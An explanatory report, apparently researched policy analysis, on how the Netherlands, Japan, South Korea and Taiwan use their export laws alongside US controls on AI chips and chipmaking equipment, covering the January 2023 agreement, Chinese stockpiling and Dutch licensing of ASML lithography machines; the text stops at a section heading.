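# How the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan align with US chip export controls

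## Why US chip controls depend on four other governments

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to chipmaking equipment (the machines, parts and software that factories use to make chips). US officials fear that China's armed forces will use the chips, and they want American firms to stay ahead in AI. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

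Much of the chip supply chain is in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each has its own export law, its own companies to protect and a great deal of trade with China. The effect of US controls therefore depends heavily on which exports these four governments choose to license.

### Who makes an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

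TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each patterned layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the material underneath. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. ASML also sells older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still produce fairly advanced chips, but it competes with Nikon of Japan in that market. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron are also strong in coating and etching, and some American firms are strong in etching.

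The finished processor is not much use for AI without fast memory beside it. This memory comes in stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are leading makers. South Korea has roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the type of memory in those stacks.

The United States is very strong in chip design, strong in some equipment and weak elsewhere. Trade figures give a rough idea of what happens when it acts alone. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.4 billion in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Those figures exclude sales routed through third markets. China's total imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July of 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, with most of the 2023 imports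 coming from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of that increase was stockpiling before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, so it overstates the lasting shift. US officials had feared such a shift, and one told Reuters in October 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

### What Washington restricted in 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the chip controls and regulates other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its summary of the October 7, 2022 rule describes three main changes (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The rule added advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them, to the US control list. It required licences for items bound for supercomputers or chip production in China, and it claimed authority over more goods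 made outside the United States. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022) noted that the rule also restricted what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories.

Much of this depended on the definition of "advanced-node", which refers to the fineness of the manufacturing process. The 2022 thresholds were 16 nanometres or below for logic chips (the ones that compute), 18 nanometres or below for DRAM, and 128 layers or more for NAND, the flash memory in storage drives. The Bureau has since revised the definition twice. It generally applied a presumption of denial to US-controlled chips bound for China, meaning that it would normally refuse licence applications. Allen and Goldston point out that this made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

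Nvidia found a way around the chip rule within months. The rule covered its A100 and H100 processors, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second but keeping computing power high. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on H800s. The Bureau concluded that the substitutes were nearly as good for training AI, and in October 2023 it based the rule instead on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area). Slowing the link no longer exempted a chip. The same update extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

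Washington has not applied its own controls consistently. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Later conditions for some advanced chips, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. Such sales make it harder for Washington to ask allies to turn down Chinese orders.

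### Four kinds of control

A list-based control names a type of item and requires a licence to export it. The US list gives each type a code. In December 2024 the Bureau added HBM to the code that covers AI chips, so a memory stack needed a licence even when it was not attached to a processor. Lists are clear, but that clarity lets a designer aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did.

An end-user control restricts sales to named buyers. The main American one is the Entity List, which includes the Chinese technology company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura. Companies can sometimes avoid these restrictions by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not list Honor, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close that kind of gap with an Affiliates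 Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal with China. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is on no control list. For example, an American exporter needs a licence to sell an ordinary vacuum pump if it knows the pump will go into a Chinese factory making advanced-node chips. Before October 2022 the United States reserved such controls for weapons of mass destruction, but it now uses them more freely. A rule of November 16, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China,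 Macau or certain other countries (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could legally rent them in a third country.

A servicing control requires a licence for maintaining, repairing or supplying parts for machines that a customer already has. It is one type of services control, Allen and Goldston's term for controls on what people and firms do even when no controlled item changes hands. In October 2022 the Bureau told all "US persons", meaning both individuals and companies, that they needed a licence for any activity supporting advanced-node production in China. The rule covers an American engineer who tunes a machine in such a factory, even if the machine contains nothing American, but not a Dutch engineer doing the same job.

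### How the United States reaches goods made abroad

Export law normally covers goods leaving a country's own territory, so US law would not ordinarily cover a memory stack shipped from South Korea to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, the US claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule dates from 1959, and for sixty years it covered mainly military items and satellites.

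*Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, breaks the rule into three tests. They concern the product, the inputs used to make it, and the place or buyer it is going to. HBM shows how they work together:

1. The product is on the US control list, as HBM has been since December 2024.
2. The maker used controlled US technology or software, or made the product in a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology. In a modern memory factory this is hard to avoid.
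3. The destination or the customer is one that the rule covers.

A Korean HBM stack that meets all three conditions is "subject to" US export rules, and the seller needs a US licence to ship it from Korea to China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the US only had to add HBM to the list, because the rule for advanced computing items already existed.

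Since 2020, a broader version of the rule, without the product test, has applied to some companies on the Entity List, starting with Huawei. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, was fined $300 million under it. Seagate had shipped machines to its factory in Singapore, which was allowed, used them to coat the surfaces of hard drives, and then sold the drives to Huawei. Ordinary hard drives were not restricted, but the machines were the product of controlled US technology, so nothing made with them could be sold to Huawei.

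In December 2024 the Bureau went further and claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip. It counts a chip as US-origin if American machines helped to make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world. The Bureau exempted countries with equivalent controls of their own, but South Korea did not qualify.

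Although American law reaches that far, Washington still needs allies, probably more because the law is hard to enforce abroad than because it could be challenged in court. *Out of Control* argues that the Entity List version breaks international law or soon will, since it restricts goods with no bearing on security, but also finds that foreign governments have no effective forum in which to challenge it. To enforce the law, the Bureau has to find out about shipments between two foreign countries. It had $222.4 million for its work worldwide in fiscal 2024, and Alan Estevez, who ran it at the time, told Congress that its data tools were inadequate. Officials in the exporting country are better placed to notice such shipments. The obvious penalty for a foreign firm that refuses to comply is to cut it off from American technology, but doing that to ASML would hurt the factories that make Nvidia's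 chips.

### What the four governments can do in law

The table below draws on Allen and Goldston's country surveys. It shows the four governments' positions in March 2025, with one later change for Taiwan, and the US position in late 2026. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Government | List-based controls beyond the agreed international lists | End-user controls | End-use controls | Services controls | Can a control single out China? | Does it reach goods made abroad? |
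|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Entity List; extension to affiliates suspended until January 10, 2027 | WMD and military uses, supercomputers, advanced-node production; data centres renting to Chinese firms (rule of November 2026) | WMD, and support for advanced-node production in China | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation | None; only through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses | No | No |
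| Japan | Yes, under Article 48 of its foreign exchange law | A list tied to WMD and some military uses | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No | No |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, for items that a group of partner countries controls | A denial list tied to UN sanctions | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Its own entity list, with Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on it since June 2025 | WMD | None in export law | Partly: 12 categories of wafer-making equipment | No |

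The survey found that, as of March 2025, no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies, but Taiwan did so three months later, as the table shows. The table leaves out laws that have similar effects but are not called export controls. For example, South Korean companies need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and Taiwan has screened its chipmakers' investments in China since 2002.

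The gap is widest in the last column. In 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, as part of a dispute with South Korea. A World Bank analysis later showed that Japanese producers moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea and kept selling. Japanese law could not restrict sales from there. A Dutch or Japanese equipment maker could in principle respond to a national control in the same way, although production of lithography machines would be far harder to move than production of chemicals.

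### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do the job

Allied governments already coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the committee that the West used to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. Its member states draw up common lists of dual-use goods and then write them into national law. Most allied export control systems developed around Wassenaar and three similar groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology.

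The Wassenaar Arrangement was close to useless for the chip controls. Every member has to agree before an item goes on a list, and Russia is a member. The European Commission has complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The process is slow even when nobody obstructs it. Members usually get one chance a year to add items, and an addition can take up to three years under good conditions. Nvidia announced its H20 chip in November 2023, only a month after the US rule it was designed to comply with. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states", and the American controls targeted China. That restriction would remain even if Russia were removed and could no longer block new controls.

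Like-minded governments have tried an informal workaround, known in the field as "Wassenaar minus one". They agree to control items that the full group will not list, and each then imposes the controls under its own law, if that law allows it.

### Can the Netherlands and Japan control items outside Wassenaar?

Two CSIS publications appear to contradict each other. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Benson and Linafelter (2026) write that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot impose unilateral controls on items that Wassenaar does not cover. The claim matters for the MATCH Act, the 2026 US bill that sets allies a deadline to adopt equipment controls equivalent to the American ones, because a deadline is pointless if the two governments have no legal power to comply.

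The Netherlands and Japan can legally control chipmaking equipment that no international list covers, and both have done so. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring export licences for such equipment. It cited Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan did the same that year for 23 types of equipment. It relied on Article 48 of the 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which allows controls on exports that the government judges to obstruct international peace and security. The Netherlands added older DUV machines in September 2024 and announced controls on further measuring and testing equipment in January 2025. Japan announced another 21 items that same month.

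Weaker versions of the claim hold up better. The European Union cannot order its members to adopt chip controls, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese system is set up to name China as the target. Benson and Linafelter also argue that joining a small formal group to control DUV machines would take slow and difficult legislative work in both countries. That may be true of a binding treaty-like arrangement, or of powers that neither country has, such as a foreign direct product rule, but not of putting DUV machines on a national list, which the Dutch government has done.

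Their description did fit South Korea, at least until recently. Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control only items that the four international groups had agreed to control. In August 2024 an amendment added items controlled under "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could plausibly include an ad hoc group such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

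### Is the obstacle law or will?

Allen and Goldston write that a government needs three things for effective export controls: legal authority, the capacity to enforce them (staff, money and tools), and will. They conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot by itself explain why allies have lagged behind Washington.

The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the legal power to impose list-based controls in October 2022, under Article 9 and Article 48 respectively. They announced their controls in March 2023, and these took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. Drafting takes time, but neither parliament had to create a new power first. South Korea did change its law, but by March 2025, seven months after the amendment, the government had not used its new power on advanced chip technology. This suggests that legal power alone is not enough to make a government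 adopt controls, though it isn't proof, because seven months is a short time and included a president's impeachment.

On paper, the American controls on services and most of the allied ones rest on the same idea, that a government may restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the Bureau decided that helping to make advanced-node chips in China could count as such help. Its allies have not read their own rules that way, and Allen and Goldston treat this as a political choice. Allied officials told them in interviews that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing laws to impose restrictions they had earlier thought would need new laws. Legal limits of this kind seem to depend partly on how badly a government wants to act. Still, the American reading is arguably a stretch, and an official in The Hague or Tokyo could reject it in good faith.

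The conclusion is weaker for controls on named buyers, because Dutch law has no counterpart to the Entity List. To restrict a particular Chinese company, the Netherlands would have to go through EU sanctions, which need the agreement of all member governments. But Dutch law limits how openly the government can target China more than how many licences it can refuse. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister in 2023, called the country's policy "country-neutral", but she also said that officials weigh the end-user and the destination of each application. A licensing office that works this way can refuse a Chinese factory and approve a Taiwanese one without any regulation mentioning China.

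Capacity is the hardest of the three to judge. The only budget comparison available is between the United States and Germany, which planned to give its export control office a little over half of what the US Bureau of Industry and Security received. Germany is not one of the four governments, so the comparison doesn't show how well the Netherlands or South Korea could enforce a stricter rule.

The governments are reluctant to follow US controls partly because their companies sell so much to China. ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue there. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, as did roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, though that figure includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China. The governments also fear Chinese retaliation, and some of their resistance is to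 the way Washington asks for cooperation. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has reason to play up a quarrel between allies, but in the remarks it reports, Sjoerdsma objected on grounds of sovereignty and did not claim that his government lacked the legal power to act.

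All of these controls work by licensing a sale, a shipment or a service. Some people have proposed a stricter control, remotely authorizable chips, which keep running at full capability only while they receive valid permissions from one or more outside parties. No government requires such chips today, so the best evidence on whether these four governments would accept them is what they have agreed to, refused and delayed since 2022.

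## The January 2023 agreement between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, neither the Netherlands nor Japan had agreed to follow. Washington could do a lot by itself in the short term because nearly every Chinese chip factory used American machines. The bigger risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms, with their American rivals shut out of part of the Chinese market, might later find it worthwhile to develop replacements for the machines that China could no longer buy. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) called the US decision "a major diplomatic gamble" and estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

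The paper gives two reasons why Washington didn't wait. Chinese companies were already buying equipment as fast as they could, and a long negotiation would have given them more time. US officials also wanted to prove they were not asking allies to bear costs the United States would not bear itself.

### How the three governments reached a deal

The talks began before the American rule. In November 2022 Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told the newspaper NRC that the Netherlands had been talking intensively with the Americans for two years and that a deal was possible within months. She added that her country would not copy the American restrictions "one-to-one" (WorldECR, 2022). ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, was less accommodating. The Dutch government had kept the company's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in December he told NRC that "ASML has already sacrificed",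 according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022).

All three governments worried that if their own companies pulled out of China, foreign competitors would take the business. Emily Benson of CSIS made this point in The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*. The worry gave each government a reason to hold back, but also a reason to act together if they acted at all.

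In January 2023 President Joe Biden met separately with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to press for tighter controls (Durbin and Madhani, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch and Japanese*, 2023). Dutch and Japanese officials then came to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. These ended in an agreement on January 27, sixteen weeks after the American rule. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion DUV machines, and that Japan would put similar limits on Nikon. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not settled all the details.

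### Why none of them published the terms

Bloomberg reported the agreement the same day, but the governments would barely discuss it. Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, told reporters the following Tuesday, "We can't talk about the deal right now," and suggested that they ask the Dutch and the Japanese. This was the most direct official American acknowledgement up to then, according to *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (Alper and Shepardson, 2023). Rutte had warned on the day of the talks that any result might not be "very visible". When a reporter asked whether ASML would need to know, he answered that the government's communications with the company were private too (Reuters, *Dutch PM Rutte*, 2023). Two days later ASML said it did not know the details.

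The Dutch and Japanese governments feared that China would retaliate against their companies. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a law firm's note, gives this as the reason they kept quiet about the agreement and each drafted their own measures instead of adopting the American ones. Beijing knew that a deal existed, since its foreign ministry had been warning "relevant countries" about one for weeks. Secrecy probably left Chinese officials without a text to respond to. It also let both governments present their later rules as national decisions aimed at no particular country, which would have been awkward beside a signed agreement about China.

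Washington kept the agreement secret as a concession to its allies. CSIS says the White House would have loved a signing ceremony, and argues that it got the deal partly because it respected the allies' wish for discretion. Secrecy also helped the White House at home, because critics could not point to omissions in a text they had never seen.

The deal is also still hard to assess because of its secrecy. The Dutch and Japanese governments eventually had to publish their lists of controlled machines, but a Dutch licensing office can move from judging applications case by case to a presumption of denial without announcing it. So two countries with identical lists can have very different policies.

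### How CSIS worked out the contents

The CSIS paper appeared on March 1, 2023, before either ally had announced anything. It drew on sources who confirmed two parts of the deal. The allies would restrict advanced lithography machines, and they would not let their companies "backfill", meaning sell China substitutes for equipment that American firms could no longer supply. The paper inferred most of the rest from three kinds of evidence.

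In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography machines, which project chip patterns onto wafers, so these were the obvious thing for Washington to ask the two countries to restrict. The American rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from making advanced-node chips but to leave older production alone. Of the five main types of lithography machine, the oldest dates from the 1980s and was irrelevant to that goal, and the Dutch were already withholding the newest, EUV, from China. That left three types of DUV machine. A US government commission had recommended in 2021 that controls cover immersion DUV, the most advanced of the three. China's leading lithography company, SMEE, was already marketing poor versions of the two older types, so a ban on those would have been easier to get around.

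The third kind of evidence was legal. Wassenaar's list covers a lithography machine if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if a set formula puts the smallest features it can print at 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the formula puts their smallest features above 45 nanometres, so the list doesn't cover them. Wassenaar therefore gave the Dutch power over EUV machines only, and a deal that added anything new needed another legal basis. CSIS suggested Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation as a possible basis. It covers items that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and it would have let the cabinet act without a vote in parliament, where the governing coalition had a thin majority.

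The reconstruction was right on its main point, that the Dutch rules would cover immersion machines, although they covered only the most advanced ones. It was wrong about the legal basis, which was Article 9, on public security. Mayer Brown had identified that article a day before the CSIS paper came out. There is weaker evidence for CSIS's expectation that both allies would follow the American approach to licensing, a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories. The Dutch minister said in March that officials would look at each application individually, according to DutchNews.nl (2023), and Allen and Goldston cite a Reuters report from July that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

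### What the delay cost

Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect in late July, nine and a half months after the American rule, and the Dutch ones in September. Dutch companies could still complete deliveries under existing licences until January 1, 2024, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023). Chinese buyers therefore had almost fifteen months between the first American restrictions and the full effect of the Dutch ones, and for most of that time they knew roughly what to expect.

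China's equipment imports rose 72 percent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data. The 2023 months fall almost entirely between the allied announcements and the start of enforcement, and the rise is the usual evidence that Chinese buyers used this period to stockpile. Allen and Goldston attribute the rise to "a massive stockpiling effort" that the delay made possible.

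That is probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence on its own. June and July 2022 came before the American controls as well as the allied ones, so the change combines purchases that Chinese firms brought forward, orders they moved from American suppliers to Dutch and Japanese ones, and ordinary growth. The totals also don't separate the machines the new rules would restrict from those they would not. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, the Financial Times itself reported that much of the buying was for production the curbs did not cover.

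The baseline is odd too. Mobile World Live gives customs totals for January to July imports of $21.6 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023, a fall of 17 percent. The 2022 total averages about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice the monthly rate in the Financial Times figure for that June and July. Either those two months were very slow or the newspaper counted a narrower range of machines. In both cases, 72 percent is a poor guide to the overall change in imports.

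Most of the surge seems to have come after July. Tsui (2024) reported in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports* that China's imports of this equipment reached almost $40 billion in 2023, up 14 percent. Subtracting the first seven months leaves about $22 billion for August to December, or $4.4 billion a month, compared with roughly $2.7 billion a month in the same period of 2022. The June and July figures therefore probably exaggerate the stockpiling in percentage terms but leave out most of its dollar value.

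Lithography gives clearer evidence, because the Dutch controls were mainly about lithography and ASML had made a forecast. In January 2023 Wennink, who already assumed some restrictions were coming, expected the company's sales to China to be flat that year. Shen reports in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that by the end of July China had imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the full year. Since Wennink had expected restrictions, demand that far above the forecast very likely came from customers rushing to buy before the controls took effect.

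Stockpiling for one deadline does not fully explain the imports, though. After the Dutch delivery period ended, they reached $25.9 billion in the first seven months of 2024, a record for that part of the year. Chinese firms bought some of this equipment because they feared further controls, and some for factories making older chips. AJOT notes that ASML's Chinese sales in the second quarter of 2024, almost half of its revenue, consisted of older, unrestricted systems.

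China bought chipmaking machines before the allied controls took effect. An independent analyst quoted in the Huawei paper estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would legally own enough advanced DUV machines to support more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 and 7 nanometres. CSIS put its capacity at the time at about 35,000, roughly a third of it for 7 nanometres. Faster allied controls would not have stopped SMIC from learning to make 7-nanometre chips, since it was selling them by July 2022, but they could have limited how many it made. It's less clear that the delay was avoidable. If Washington had waited to start with its allies in the summer of 2023, Chinese firms could have stockpiled American machines as well.

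### The gaps Kevin Wolf listed

A month after the agreement, Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the US Commerce Department under President Obama, told a Senate committee about several American controls that the deal apparently left out. In his testimony, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls, and Other Economic Tools* (2023), he said the allies would not restrict sales to named companies or their own citizens' support for advanced-node production in China. They would also have no controls specific to supercomputers or to China's own makers of chipmaking equipment. He said Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China things that their American competitors could not.

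The first gap matters because a chip factory needs expertise as well as machines. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC received significant foreign technical advice both before and after October 2022, but afterwards only from people who were not "US persons". Allen and Goldston's survey of March 2025 shows this gap almost unchanged. The survey mentions an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for some machines already in China. If true, that narrows the gap for ASML's equipment, but a Dutch consultant could still advise a Chinese factory.

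The memory maker YMTC shows the effect of the lack of end-user controls. Washington put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, after which American firms needed a licence to sell it anything. According to press reports cited by CSIS, YMTC later restarted advanced production with the help of Dutch and Japanese equipment, subsidies, American machines it already owned and improved Chinese ones. Japan has since narrowed this gap slightly. In January 2025 it added 42 entities to its end-user list, and its officials told Allen and Goldston that they planned another list for buyers who might divert goods to military use. Neither amounts to a list of chip companies, and the Netherlands has no end-user list.

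The gap over Chinese toolmakers could eventually hurt the allies most. The American rule restricts exports that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking equipment, even when the item sold is an ordinary component. Allied end-use controls had no equivalent in March 2025, although longer Dutch and Japanese item lists now cover some of the more advanced equipment. A Japanese supplier of unlisted parts could therefore help a Chinese firm that will later compete with Tokyo Electron. The ten largest Chinese equipment makers increased their revenue by 39 percent in the first half of 2023, to $2.2 billion. Wennink, by contrast, argued that refusing to sell machines to China would push it to develop the technology itself, and that "ultimately they will get there".

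The case for the MATCH Act in 2026 rests on the claim that allied equipment controls still fall short of the American ones. Judged against Wolf's list, this claim is largely true. Japan has made limited progress on named buyers, and the Dutch may have tightened their servicing decisions, but the legal gaps over citizens' work and Chinese toolmakers appear to remain.

### A breakthrough or a partial alignment?

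Wolf thought the deal would likely be "a significant accomplishment" despite the gaps. As far as he knew, it was the first time since the Cold War that allies had agreed to control specific items for a specific country outside the multilateral groups without an invasion prompting them. CSIS went further and called it a major diplomatic achievement for all three countries. Clete Willems, a partner at Wolf's law firm, was more doubtful. He told a House committee in early February that the deal "may be a Pyrrhic victory", and that a key open question was whether the allies would include controls on persons and end uses, as WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* reported. The allies did not match the American rule on either.

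Some evidence suggests that American firms lost out. Tokyo Electron made 43 percent of its sales in China in one quarter of 2023, up from 24 percent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). An industry source told CSIS that Japanese firms had been "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" as American ones withdrew. But Tokyo Electron's growth came from less advanced machines, many of which American companies could also sell to Chinese factories making older chips. A company's China share also rises when its sales elsewhere fall. More importantly, the disadvantage began in October 2022, when Washington acted alone. The January deal reduced it, but by less than American toolmakers wanted.

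Complaints about lost sales may have made the remaining gaps harder to close. Wolf told the senators that allied officials were "quite skeptical of the true motives" behind American requests and that some suspected protectionism. He recommended offering allies benefits such as better market access, and criticised the Biden administration for not discussing any in public. Three years later, Park (2026) argued in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States still had to offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

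The Netherlands and Japan agreed to only partial alignment with the US controls, though the agreement was a breakthrough by the standards of the previous thirty years. They accepted limits on the most important chipmaking machines, which they could add to their own control lists and license themselves. They did not adopt the American controls that would have required them to name Chinese chip companies or restrict their own engineers.

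## The Netherlands: licensing ASML's machines

The Dutch government was already keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China when it joined the January 2023 agreement. It has since extended its licensing rules to older lithography machines and other equipment in three steps. ASML's immersion DUV machines are named NXT followed by a number, which is higher for newer models.

| In force | Equipment | Who decided on sales to China before | What changed |
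|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | EUV machines | The Hague, which had licensed one sale | The government left ASML's application unanswered |
| September 1, 2023 | NXT:2000i and later, some deposition equipment, EUV parts | The companies, as far as Dutch law went | Exports outside the EU need a Dutch licence |
| September 7, 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Washington, for some advanced factories | The Hague decides |
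| April 1, 2025 | Measuring and inspection equipment, more deposition equipment, upgrades, some software | The companies, as far as Dutch law went | Exports outside the EU need a Dutch licence |
| November 15, 2025 | NXT:2000i and later, some deposition equipment | The Hague, under its national list | The licence requirement applies across the EU; The Hague still decides on Dutch exports |

### The EUV licence that never came

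Before 2019 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, according to 9DASHLINE's *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests*. In June 2019 ASML applied for a licence to deliver a machine, and seven months later it was still waiting. By then the United States was lobbying the Dutch to block the sale and China was lobbying them to permit it, as WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) reported.

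The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, spoke openly about the pressure. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he told the Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, according to DutchNews.nl. Allen and Goldston write that American officials also reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of China getting the technology. The Dutch government needed no new law to withhold the machine, since the Wassenaar list already covered EUV. Leaving the application open probably suited the government too, because Beijing could have contested a formal refusal.

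In October 2020 the defence ministry advised the foreign ministry not to grant any EUV licences for China. It argued that exports would make a NATO country much more likely to one day face weapons China had developed independently. It also mentioned an "urgent appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important strategic security partner. The advice became public in January 2023, after a freedom of information request by Het Financieele Dagblad, according to Euronews (2023).

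Allen and Goldston count this memo among the things that prompted the wider controls of 2023. But the passages Euronews quotes are about EUV, so they better explain why the Dutch government kept withholding EUV machines than why it later restricted older ones. The passages also show that Dutch officials had their own security argument. American pressure came first, but the defence ministry agreed with the Americans on the substance, so the EUV case is a poor test of whether the Dutch government would accept a control it thought unnecessary.

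The EUV policy came into question in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were worried China might have EUV technology. In his July reply to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), Sjoerdsma wrote that the authorities act when they have grounds for enforcement, but that this was "not the case" at the time. He would not say whether the US had shared any evidence.

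### How the 2023 rule picks out a machine

The Wassenaar formula, which immersion DUV machines escaped, estimates the smallest feature a machine can print as

*smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle and K is a constant that stands for how hard a factory pushes its process. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, safely above the limit of 45.

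The Dutch government kept the formula and the limit but lowered K to 0.25. For the same machine, the formula now gives about 36 nanometres, so the machine needs a licence. A DUV machine without immersion has a numerical aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, so it still doesn't need one. The government published the rule in its gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023).

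A second test separated newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, which is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one already printed. Overlay matters a lot for a Chinese factory without EUV, which has to build up its finest layers from several exposures and loses working chips when those exposures don't line up. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. It also covered pellicles, the films that protect the pattern inside an EUV machine, and certain machines that deposit or grow thin layers on a wafer. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

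The rule lets the minister withdraw a licence for foreign and security policy reasons. Around the end of 2023, the government partly revoked a licence covering shipments of the NXT:2050i and 2100i. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), this affected "a small number of customers in China". The licence covered two models and several customers, so the ministry's forecasts are a poor guide to how many machines are involved.

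### Why The Hague took over the older machines

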